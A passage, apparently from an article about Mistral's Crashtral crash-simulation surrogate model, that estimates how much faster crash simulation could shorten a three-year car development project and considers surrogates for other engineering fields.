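With $T = 3$ years and $f = 0.3$, halving the time for crash work shortens the project to 2.55 years, and making it ten times faster shortens it to 2.19 years. Even if crash work took no time, the project would last 2.1 years, so faster crash simulation alone can't quite save the full year. The saving would be smaller if other teams work in parallel, because their work could still delay the project. Carmakers will also keep some of the crash work, since Mistral itself recommends detailed simulations and physical tests for the final candidates.

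Two years is still conceivable if savings come from other stages too. A team that finds a weak structure in the first month avoids redesigning it in the twentieth, after the factory has ordered its tools. Surrogates for aerodynamics or battery cooling might shorten other parts of the schedule, but that would probably require several models, given Brandstetter's caution about using one model in many fields. Mistral describes Crashtral as the first of a family and expects to reuse its experience in representing shapes, training such networks and validating their output. Each new field would still need its own simulations, most likely from the customers.
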